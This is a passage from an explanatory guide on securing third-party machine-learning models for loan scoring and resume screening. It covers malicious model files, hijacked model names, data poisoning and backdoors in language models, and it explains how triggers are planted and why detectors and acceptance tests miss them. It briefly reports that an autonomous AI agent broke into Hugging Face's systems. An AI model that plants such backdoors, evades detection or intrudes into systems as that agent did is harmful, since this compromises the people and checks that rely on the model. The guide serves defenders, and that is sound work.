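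*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees by letting each record contribute to several models in a fixed pattern. Khaddaj and colleagues doubt that such methods can certify against more than a few poisoned records while staying competitive on real data, because accurate models depend on features that only a few records share.

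Differential privacy also limits the effect of individual records, usually by adding random noise during training. NSA recommends it for privacy and notes that it can reduce accuracy. In its strictest form, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, and m records can change it by at most e^(mε). A smaller ε means more noise. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a risky applicant has a 1% chance of approval from a model trained on clean data. Twenty inserted records could raise that chance to at most 7.4%, since e² is about 7.4. With 100 inserted records, or with 20 records and ε at 1, the limit is above 100% and gives no protection.

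### Testing by segment

The last check before deployment is to compare predicted and actual default rates in each segment, using loans that went through the ledger check and were not used in training. Comparing the new model's decisions with the old one's is also useful. Neither test will reveal a backdoor unless some test cases contain the trigger.

The first comparison is unreliable for small segments. The poisoned segment contains 40 of the lender's 20,000 test loans, and 8 of those 40 defaulted. The poisoned model predicts a risk of 13.3%, or about 5 defaults. But even if 13.3% were the true risk, chance would produce 8 or more defaults about 15% of the time. If the lender has 500 segments of this size and investigates every gap this large, it can expect more than 70 false alarms.

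With 200 test loans in the segment and the same default rates, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The lender can add verified loans from earlier years to the test sets for small segments. It can also merge similar segments, but this dilutes the effect of an attack on any one of them.

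## Checking the origin and files of a third-party model

The employer can check its 20,000 applications record by record, but it will probably never see the text its downloaded model learned from. Before testing how the model behaves, it can still find out who released the files, whether anyone has changed them since, and whether they are safe to open.

### Training, downloading or renting

How much an organisation can check depends on how it gets the model.

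| Option | What the organisation can inspect | What it can't see | Who can change the model later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train in-house | Records, training code and weights | Little, apart from the inner workings of outside libraries | Its own staff |
| Download weights | Every file in the download | Usually the training data, often the training code | Its own staff, if it keeps a copy |
| Use a hosted service | Outputs and any documents the supplier provides | Weights, code and training data | The supplier, at any time |

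An ordinary computer can train boosted trees on 100,000 loans in minutes, so the lender has little reason to buy a model unless it wants a tabular foundation model or a ready-made score. The employer can't afford to pretrain a language model, so it has to download one or rent access to one. With a hosted service, the employer never has to open the model's files, and any code in them runs on the supplier's machines. But it can't examine the weights or keep them fixed.

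### Model files that run code

Developers share models on public hubs, the largest of which is Hugging Face. A model's page there holds its weights, settings, documentation and sometimes programs. Just opening the weights can be dangerous if they are in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects.

Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* that a pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved object. Some instructions import a function by name and call it. Python needs these calls to rebuild a legitimate model, but an attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands. The commands run while the file is loading, before the employer scores any resumes.

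SafeTensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the weights, so the file contains no code to run. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 model repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and still found pickle files in about 45% of them. Some developers add a SafeTensors copy but leave the old pickle file in place. Others fine-tune a SafeTensors model and republish it with a pickle file that holds the training settings.

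The lender can run into the same problem, because Python users often save tree models as pickle files. If a consultant supplies an XGBoost model, the lender can ask for it in JSON, a plain data format that XGBoost also supports.

A weights-only format such as SafeTensors doesn't protect against a backdoor, which consists of ordinary numbers in the weights, or against programs elsewhere in the download. For example, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a page that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The page told users to run a script, which on Windows downloaded software that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

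### What scanners miss

Hubs scan uploaded models for malicious code, often by looking for functions on a list of dangerous ones. A restricted loader instead calls only functions on a list of permitted ones. Kellas and colleagues tested both approaches on 84 malicious models, some real and some made for testing, and 252 harmless ones.

| Tool | How it works | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
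|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Searches the file for dangerous functions | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Watches the file load | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Permits a fixed list of functions | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall, their own tool | Permits a list made for each model library | 0 | 51 |

Five of the models that ModelScan missed used functions that weren't on its list, and three fetched further code only while running. ModelTracer flags only four kinds of system call and ignores file reads and writes.

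The restricted loaders stopped every attack but also blocked many harmless models. PyTorch, the main library for building such models, has used its weights-only loader by default since late 2024. But some libraries built on PyTorch turn that loader off so that their own models will load, which leaves users dependent on scanners again.

Nabeel and Starov (2026), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, warn that malicious code can also stay inactive until the model makes a prediction. They report that hub scanners miss some abuse of functions in TensorFlow, another widely used library.

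### How common malicious models are

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a tool that monitored 77,974 Hugging Face models as they ran. It flagged 23, or about one in 3,400, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. Some opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker control the computer remotely. The true number may be higher, because the researchers inspected only the flagged models by hand and left out about 12% of their collection, which needed extra software to run. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), which also monitored models as they ran, found four pieces of real malware on Hugging Face. One was a reverse shell, and Hugging Face removed that model within two days of the report.

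Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, reports much larger numbers in *4M Models Scanned*. By April 2025, it had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. But its scanner treats any ability to run unapproved code as unsafe, so the total may include many models made without malicious intent. None of these counts covers backdoors in the weights, and a weights-only file containing one would pass all of these scans.

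Malware is so rare that a scanner's warning is weak evidence of it. If one model in 3,400 is malicious and the scanner performs as ModelScan did, about 240 harmless models will set off a warning for every malicious one it catches. Staff who see that many false alarms will probably start ignoring the warnings. Refusing pickle files is a simpler policy for the employer because nobody has to guess the author's intentions.

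### Trusted names in other hands

Software usually fetches a model from Hugging Face by its owner's name and the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed that after an owner deletes their account, anyone can register the owner's name and upload a different model under the original model's name.

If the owner deletes the account, downloads fail until someone claims the name, so the employer might notice an outage. A switch to an attacker's files can be harder to notice after a company takeover. If the supplier transfers its models to a new parent company and then closes its old account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, and the employer's software keeps working. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirection stops and the same request fetches the attacker's files, with no outage.

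Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. They registered one from each, uploaded models containing a reverse shell, gained access to the machines that ran them and later removed the harmful code. An employer could therefore receive a stranger's model through a well-known cloud provider without visiting the hub. Google now checks daily for models whose owners have disappeared, but the researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to names an attacker could claim.

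Attackers can also give a model a name that resembles a genuine one, as they did with the imitation of OpenAI's model. Popularity is poor evidence that a model is genuine. The imitation reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, because all but ten of the accounts that liked it had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns.

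An intruder in the hub's own systems could alter files without changing any names. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke in that July through a malicious dataset that ran code during processing. OpenAI later announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models. But the agent got in through a dataset, which is a reason to treat a downloaded set of sample resumes as cautiously as a downloaded model.

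### Pinning a version and checking its signature

The employer should request the model by exact version as well as name. Hugging Face stores models in Git, a system that gives each saved version an identifier calculated from its contents. Saraf and Balassiano recommend writing this identifier into the code that downloads the model. If someone took over the name and replaced the files, the download would fail because the new files couldn't have the old identifier. Labels such as "main" or "v2" don't give this protection, because the owner can move them to new files.

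They also recommend copying the model to the organisation's own storage after checking it, so that later changes at the hub can't affect the copy. The employer should also search its code for other references to outside models, which can be easy to miss in default settings, examples and comments.

Pinning ensures that the employer gets the same files every time, but the first download could already have been bad. A cryptographic signature helps establish who released the files. The publisher signs a list of the files' hashes, and the employer checks the list the same way it would check a signed dataset. The list should cover every file in the download, including scripts and settings.

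The employer also has to know whose key it is using. Whoever imitated OpenAI's model could have signed the files with their own key and posted the matching public key on the same page, and the check would have passed. The employer should get the key from somewhere else, such as the supplier's own website or the contract.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed these exact files, but not that the model is sound. A dishonest supplier can sign a backdoored model, and an honest one can unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned data. Anyone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures. Still, a signature makes it hard for the supplier to deny having released a model that later turns out to be harmful.

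### Opening the model in isolation

The employer should first open the model on a machine with no internet connection, saved passwords or applicant data, so that a reverse shell can't connect to an attacker and malicious code can't steal passwords. Staff should log every program the model starts and every network address it tries to contact. A text classifier doesn't need to do either, so any such attempt is a reason to reject the model or at least find an explanation. Staff should also score some invented resumes, in case malicious code runs only when the model makes a prediction.

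Files that show no suspicious behavior in a test may still be unsafe. The malware that HiddenLayer found checked for signs of a virtual machine or an analyst's tools. The script on the hub also took its commands from a public web page, so the attacker could change the attack without altering any files on the hub, and a scan of those files would not have shown what the script would do later.

If the supplier offers only a pickle file, the employer can open it on the isolated machine, save the weights in SafeTensors, and wipe the machine. The employer should check the publisher's signature before converting the file, because the signature won't match the converted copy, and then sign that copy itself.

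### Tracing what the model was built from

An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model. For the employer's text model, it should name the base model and its exact version, everyone who fine-tuned it, the datasets they used, and the training software. Gogia, an analyst quoted on longform.social, would also include the country where the model runs and argues that suppliers must keep the list current because models change without a new purchase.

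The employer needs this history because a model can inherit a backdoor from the one it was built on, and it may be impossible to tell a product's origin from its name. The American company Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

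Buyers can partly check a supplier's account of a downloaded model's origin by comparing its weights with those of the declared parent. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so the two sets should be similar if the account is true. Buyers can't make this comparison with a hosted service. The comparison also won't reveal distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Even the company whose model is being copied may struggle to notice it. In PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compares separating distillation requests from legitimate ones to searching for needles in a haystack.

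### What to put in the contract

The contract matters most for a hosted service, where the employer can inspect so little. It could require the supplier to:

- state the base model, its developer and the sources of training data, and accept liability if the statement is false;
- sign every release;
- give notice, say 30 days, before changing the model, and keep the old version running in the meantime;
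- report any break-in or suspected poisoning promptly, including at its own suppliers;
- let the employer or an outside auditor examine its training and security records.

"Changing the model" needs a definition broad enough to include new instructions or filters placed in front of the weights. Either could affect who gets an interview, but a supplier might announce only new weights. Notice of an update also has to lead to new tests when the update arrives.

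A free download usually comes with no such promises. IANS reports that Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer whose models they used. An employer without such an agreement has to do all the checking itself or pay an intermediary that will take responsibility for the model.

### Chinese open-weight models

Some organisations would reject a model because of where its developer is based. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a report on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. They compare these models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. That equipment spread because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue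 that models are harder to trace than equipment, because users can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including an AI bill of materials, a standard for documenting where models come from, and a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions. These are proposals, but an employer with federal contracts has a practical reason to consider them now.

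The report's most relevant evidence for resume screening concerns hidden behaviour. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. The effect resembles a backdoor, whether or not anyone intended it. A resume screener might conceivably react similarly to a candidate who had worked for a Tibetan charity, and the employer would have to test for that.

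Other parts of the report matter less for choosing a resume screener. It describes an attacker who broke into South Korean financial institutions using a tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The committees also warn that people can cheaply strip the safeguards from a model made by Zhipu, another Chinese developer. Both problems are serious, but an employer can't prevent them by choosing a different screener. The committees also accept that running Chinese models on US servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

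The case for these models starts with cost and quality. IANS reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. According to Bot Mutiny, the best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* concludes that Chinese models seem to have caught up with their global counterparts or overtaken them. The chairmen don't dispute the appeal. Their press release, House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), says the investigation examined whether US strategy ensures that buyers don't have to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

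Control is another advantage. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, the safety filters on commercial hosted models blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. Its staff instead ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on their own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The employer could also keep resumes in-house, freeze the weights and test them as often as it liked. But it couldn't determine a developer's intentions by inspecting the billions of numbers in a model's weights, whether the model was Chinese or American.

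Country of origin is a reasonable guide to how much testing a model needs, but it can't replace the other checks. A buyer who trusted Cursor's American brand would have missed its Chinese base model, and the page that imitated OpenAI's model used an American company's reputation to spread malware. A smaller or older model may also be good enough for a task as narrow as sorting resumes, which would give the employer less reason to accept a supplier it distrusts.

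If a company chooses a Chinese model, it should make the model easy to replace in case the rules change. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately.

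## Testing a third-party model for hidden behaviour

The employer can confirm who published a text model and open its files safely without knowing whether the weights contain a backdoor. Someone who controls the model can plant one, and so can an outsider who publishes poisoned text that the developer later collects for pretraining. In both cases, the backdoor is in the weights before the employer starts fine-tuning.

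### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean applications changes a model's weights but may not erase a backdoor. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) describes an attack that altered pretrained text models so that a meaningless word such as "cf" controlled their output, even after fine-tuning. On ordinary text, the fine-tuned models performed as well as clean ones. The attacker needed only limited knowledge of the victim's data.

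Fine-tuning mostly changes the weights that affect the penalty on the training examples. A text model stores a list of numbers for each word or word fragment it knows. If "cf" appears in none of the 20,000 applications, fine-tuning leaves its numbers largely unchanged. Fine-tuning does change the later layers, nearer the output, which can break the link between the word and the attacker's chosen result. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), fine-tuning removes backdoors in those layers but has little effect on poisoned weights in the first layers.

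An attacker can prepare a backdoor for a label that the model doesn't have yet. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) did this with an image model. The trigger had no effect until a customer fine-tuned the model to add that label, which completed the backdoor. Only retraining several layers disrupted it, which may reduce accuracy. Retraining more layers can also make the employer more vulnerable to false records in its own training data, as Jagielski and colleagues' film-review test showed.

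Some attacks don't require training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that edits a language model's weights directly, using 15 clean examples and a poisoned version of each. Its success rate was often nearly 100% on models with 1.5 and 6 billion weights. The report also describes triggers that are topics, such as computer science, rather than fixed wording. In a resume screener, such a trigger would be hard to recognise because many honest candidates write about the same topic.

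### Poisoned public text

Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Humpty Dumpty*, attacked a resume search engine by changing what a model learned from Wikipedia. The engine used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. When a recruiter searched for "iOS", the engine also searched for the words with the closest embeddings. The attacker added an invented word to a resume, where it could pass for a Skype name. The attacker also added text to the training corpus that used the word as if it were related to "iOS", so that the engine would include it in searches for "iOS".

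The researchers tried this with 18 search terms and about 2,000 resumes. In one type of embedding, adding an average of 661 word sequences made the invented word the closest neighbour of 94% of the terms. When the engine added only the closest neighbour to each search word, the attacker's resume rose from a median rank of 88th to first in searches for the term alone. In searches for full job titles, it rose from 103rd to sixth. Filtering out unnatural sentences didn't stop the attack, because the attacker could make the added text look natural.

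Schuster and colleagues added the text to their own copy of Wikipedia, so they didn't test whether real editors would have removed it. Their attack also didn't have to work on newer language models, which adjust the numbers representing a word to fit the surrounding sentence.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned text an attacker needs to add to a large language model's training data. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training data included 250 of these documents, but the attack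 failed with 100.

The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but it took no more poisoned documents to backdoor them. For a model with 13 billion weights, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing chat model, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share, so the employer can't rely on extra clean applications to dilute a backdoor.

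Gibberish is easier to teach than a hidden preference for certain candidates, and the study didn't turn its pretrained models into classifiers. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output to German. But Reese and colleagues cite a study in which poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough for three of four attacks to persist through the later training that makes a model helpful and safe.

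### Why acceptance tests miss a backdoor

Before using the model, the employer would normally test it on applications it kept out of training. If a trigger occurs naturally once in a million applications, the chance that 10,000 test cases include it is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1%

A 95% chance of the trigger turning up would require about 3 million cases, and if the trigger is an invented word, it won't occur naturally at all. Even if it did turn up, the result would look like an ordinary mistake. A screener that disagrees with recruiters 15% of the time makes about 1,500 apparent errors in 10,000 cases, and nobody would have reason to pick out the one caused by the trigger.

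### Reconstructing the trigger

Some tests search for the trigger instead of waiting for it to appear. Neural Cleanse, the standard method for image classifiers, follows three steps, as *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes:

1. For one label, find the smallest change that makes the model give that label to cases from other classes.
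2. Repeat this for every label.
3. Check whether the change for one label is much smaller than the rest. If it is, treat that change as the likely trigger.

Step 3 divides each size's distance from the median by the typical distance and treats a score above 2 as suspicious. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), such methods assume that the trigger works on cases from any class.

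Tajalli and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to tabular data and found that it missed their backdoor. Every score was below 2, and most were around 0.67. They attribute this to the attack's stealth, but the scoring method may also be part of the cause, because several of their datasets have only two labels. With two labels, the median lies halfway between the sizes of the two reconstructed changes, so both are the same distance from it. The usual scaling then gives a score of 0.67 whether or not the model has a backdoor. Credit models and resume screeners usually have two labels as well, so this score is useless for them. A buyer could instead compare the size of the reconstructed change with the sizes found in several clean models built for the same task.

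The search for a trigger can also find something harmless. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a reconstructed trigger that worked almost perfectly for a class nobody had poisoned. For the "airplane" class in a set of small photographs, the reconstruction looked like an airplane. In a credit model, the smallest change that gets everyone approved might be a very high income.

Triggers in text are harder to search for because words can't change by tiny amounts. BAIT, a tool from one of the TrojAI teams, looks for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. It tries each word fragment as the start of a reply and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to one fixed continuation. In tests on 125 language models, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 at telling backdoored models from clean ones. It wouldn't suit the employer's screener, which outputs a probability and so has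 no hidden sentence to find.

### Examining activations and weights

Activation analysis, like spectral signatures, examines a network's internal numbers for each case. Reese and colleagues report tests of linear probes, simple classifiers trained to use these numbers to separate inputs with a trigger from other inputs. The best probes averaged an AUC of 0.998 when training had placed the attacker's text directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when the text could come anywhere later. To train such a probe, the employer would need examples with the trigger, but its clean applications don't contain any.

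Other methods look for unusual statistical patterns in a model's activations. Tajalli and colleagues tried one of these, Beatrix, on their tabular backdoor and took its results as further evidence that the attack is hard to detect.

A third approach is to train a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones. The defender collects known examples of each and trains the classifier on features calculated from their weights. This requires no trigger examples, but it assumes that the suspect model resembles the collected ones in design and type of backdoor. An employer testing a downloaded resume screener would first have to make dozens of backdoored screeners.

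Inspecting weights for hidden behaviour works best when all the models started from the same weights, because the defender can subtract those weights and examine only the changes. One TrojAI detector that used this subtraction reached an AUC of 0.97 on question-answering models. On a group of object-detection models with varied triggers, it reached only 0.52, about the same as guessing, while another team's method reached 0.93.

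None of these methods transfers easily to the lender's boosted trees, which have no internal layers and don't respond smoothly to small changes in the input.

### What TrojAI found

TrojAI was a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that began work in 2020. Its testers built 19,264 models, about half with backdoors, and ran competing teams' detectors on models the teams had never seen. The table gives results for text models and for the security tasks closest to tabular data. In one of these tasks, the models used 135 features of PDF files, such as page count.

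| Task of the tested models | Models in the test set | Detection method | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of text, 2021 | 504 | Trigger reconstruction | 0.95 |
| Answering questions, 2021 | 360 | Trigger reconstruction | 0.92 |
| Answering questions, 2023 | 240 | Classifier trained on weights | 0.97 |
| Language generation, 2024 | 12 | Reconstruction of the attacker's text | 1.00 |
| Detecting malicious PDF files | 120 | Classifier trained on feature importance | 0.99 |
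| Detecting malicious Android apps | 120 | Trigger reconstruction | 0.99 |
| Detecting malicious network traffic | 48 | Trigger reconstruction | 0.71 |

The PDF result is the most encouraging for credit scoring, because the attackers had left the labels correct and some triggers used common values. But those models were small neural networks, and detectors that used only summaries of the weights did much worse on them, with an AUC of 0.67. The perfect score for language generation is based on only 12 test models.

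The results also depended on how similar the test models were to those the teams had prepared for. One team's detector did well on a set of image classifiers from December 2020 but poorly on sets from four months earlier and two months later. The testers also tried backdoors that worked less than 95% of the time. An attacker selling access to job interviews might be content with one that works half the time. Detection of these weaker backdoors fell only slightly for question-answering models, but for language generation, four detectors that had been perfect became less reliable, and the worst did little better than guessing.

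Real models are also much less likely than TrojAI's to contain a backdoor, so most warnings would be false, as with malware scanners. Suppose one in 1,000 models has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoors but wrongly flags 10% of clean models. A pass would lower the chance of a backdoor to about one in 9,000, provided the detector can recognise the kind of backdoor the attacker used. Some false alarms come from shortcuts that a clean model learned by accident, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. An attacker could exploit these too, so the employer shouldn't dismiss them.

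Removing a backdoor was harder than finding one. TrojAI scored removal by multiplying the share of the attack's success that a method eliminated by the share of the model's accuracy that it kept, so a perfect score is 1. One method reached 0.94 on image classifiers, but the best score on a leaderboard for language models in late 2024 was 0.52. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal unsolved, and they describe large language models as a security crisis because the number of possible inputs is vast and newer triggers are subtler.

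### A bank that outsources its loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors can't be detected by any practical test. In its example, a bank pays an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a model that approves or declines loans based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The model does well when the bank tests its accuracy, but Snoogle has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly. Snoogle could sell this as a service, telling customers which final digits to change in the amount they request.

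The definition involves three procedures. Approval counts as +1 and refusal as −1.

- Train is the honest training method. It produces a classifier h.
- Backdoor produces a different classifier, h′, and a secret key k.
- Activate uses k to turn any application x into a similar application x′ that gets the opposite decision: h′(x′) = −h′(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell h′ from h noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A backdoor can therefore be undetectable in this sense even if a computer with unlimited time could find it.

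The definition of undetectability has two versions. In the black-box version, the tester can only submit cases and see the results, as a customer of a hosted service would. In the white-box version, the tester also sees the weights, the design and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that white-box undetectability is strictly stronger, because a tester who can see everything can also submit cases.

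### The signature-based backdoor

The black-box result covers every training method. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Snoogle builds the backdoor from a digital signature:

1. It creates a private signing key and a public key for checking signatures.
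2. It treats each application as two parts, a message m and some less important digits z.
3. It adds a check beside the honest classifier. If z is a valid signature of m, the model gives Snoogle's chosen answer. Otherwise, it gives the honest answer.
4. To activate the backdoor, Snoogle signs m with the private key and replaces z with the signature.

Without the private key, nobody can feasibly find even one application on which the two models differ. This is true even if the bank can read the model's code, although the bank might then notice the signature check and become suspicious. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that someone who sees many altered applications still can't alter a new one to trigger it, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

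A loan form may not have enough room for a full digital signature. A common type is 512 bits long, and the last two digits of a number hold less than 7 bits, so Snoogle would need to control nearly 80 numbers. It could instead use a 30-bit secret code, which would fit in five such numbers and appear by chance about once in a billion applications. That falls short of the theorem's guarantee, but a bank that can only submit test cases still wouldn't find the code. A resume has plenty of room for a full signature.

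Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that anyone can rebuild a neural network, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that it gives the same outputs but never changes under gradient descent, the usual training method. A signature-based backdoor in such a network would survive any amount of fine-tuning. The employer would probably notice that its own training had no effect on the weights.

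### The white-box backdoor

The white-box result applies to particular networks with one hidden layer. The main example is a method called random Fourier features, which classifies an application x like this:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The method draws the lists of numbers gᵢ and the shifts bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. Snoogle follows this method on the bank's data, except that it picks lists gᵢ that look random but whose product with the secret key, gᵢ · k, is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an application then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign, so the total also changes sign and the decision flips.

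To detect this, the bank would have to tell Snoogle's lists from truly random ones, which is at least as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Many quantum-resistant codes rely on the difficulty of that problem. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for neural networks that use the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a group of points that are all connected to one another, hidden in a large random network of points.

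To expose Snoogle, the bank would have to check that it ran the right algorithm on the right data, and also supply the random numbers or verify how Snoogle chose them. However, this backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who has an application in both its original and altered forms can subtract one from the other to get the key.

### How far the theorem reaches

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to accept the risk of a backdoor. This is hard to dispute for a hosted model, because the black-box result covers every kind of model and the customer can't inspect the model's internals.

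For downloaded weights, the proof is much narrower. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box construction covers only single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution, and that the original work never tested it on a real architecture. Neither boosted trees nor the employer's text model fits that description. The lattice problem is also hard only in many dimensions, so the proof gives an attacker little assurance that a backdoor would stay undetected in a model that uses a table of 30 columns.

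A later construction covers arbitrary neural networks and language models. It converts the network into a logical circuit, hides the backdoor there with cryptography, and converts the circuit back into a network, as *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) explains. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the main tool as indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* notes that this is still impractical. Researchers are now trying to extend the simpler constructions to pretrained image classifiers.

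The theorem also assumes the attacker controls training. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors made by poisoning data would probably be detectable in the white-box sense, because methods such as spectral signatures can find them. But these methods are little help to the employer, which doesn't have its supplier's training data.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may be able to disable a backdoor that it can't detect. Goldwasser and colleagues propose running the model on several copies of each case, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. For a lender, slightly varying the income, debt and requested amount would invalidate a signature hidden in their final digits. They prove that the method protects against any change much smaller than the noise, provided the true outcomes and the data vary smoothly enough for the averaged model to stay accurate.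 But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a larger change.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that works when the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical rule. Suppose the true score is a weighted sum of the features. To score an applicant with features x, the buyer chooses a random list of numbers r, asks the model to score x + r and r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The result is the score for x, but the model never received x, so a trigger in x cannot work. The buyer doesn't need access to the model's weights but does need such a rule, and nobody knows of an exact one for who will repay a loan or do well in a job.

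### The buyer's options

Retraining gives the lender the most control. It can train boosted trees on its own 100,000 loans and choose the random numbers itself, so an outside supplier has no weights to tamper with. The employer can't repeat the pretraining, but it can fine-tune every layer, which may weaken a backdoor, and then check that its own records haven't introduced another.

The employer can also use the text model only to extract facts from each resume, such as qualifications and years of experience, and let a simple in-house model score them. A trigger would then have to produce a false fact, which a recruiter could check against the resume. However, the scoring model would miss anything the extracted facts leave out.

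Comparing the model's outputs with those of an independent model can expose a trigger when someone uses it. If an outside credit model puts an applicant's risk at 1% and the lender's own model puts it at 30%, a loan officer should look at the application. If the models disagree on 4% of 2,000 applications a month, loan officers will have 80 to review each month. The two models need to have as little in common as possible, because two screeners built on the same base model could share its backdoor, and two fine-tuned on the same 20,000 applications could both have learned from any poisoned ones.

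The lender loses little by declining the model if its own tree-based models perform about as well. The employer would have to go back to a simpler screener or have recruiters read more resumes. Declining is still the better choice if the supplier won't say what the model was built on and the employer has neither a second model to compare it with nor enough staff to review its decisions.

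## Running the model on live cases

Poison that got past the earlier checks takes effect once the lender starts using its model on real applications. Invented repayments get the targeted segment approved with no further action from the attacker. A backdoor stays inactive until somebody submits an application with the trigger, and that submission gives the lender another chance to notice the attack.

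Attackers can also target the live system. They could replace the model file on the server, raise the cut-off from 15% to 25%, or alter the program that turns a form into columns. If that program recorded zero late payments for everyone, the approved model would produce wrong scores even though its weights were unchanged. NIST warns that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. Its draft controls therefore include data pipelines and model settings in the baseline that an organisation records and controls.

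The table lists five steps for running the model safely. The last column shows how they apply to the earlier backdoor, whose trigger is three ordinary answers: home repairs, a 48-month term and payment on the 17th.

| Step | What it catches | Why the three answers can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the approved model is running | A replaced file or changed settings | The backdoor was in the model when the lender approved it |
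| Separate write access to data from access to the model | Staff who add false records and test the effect | The applicant needs neither kind of access |
| Check inputs | Impossible values and copied forms | Each answer is valid, and the combination is possible |
| Log every decision | Nothing at the time, but it helps a later investigation | The log doesn't stop the approval |
| Send doubtful cases to a person | Scores near the cut-off | The score is about 1%, far below the cut-off |

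### Confirming what is running and who can touch it

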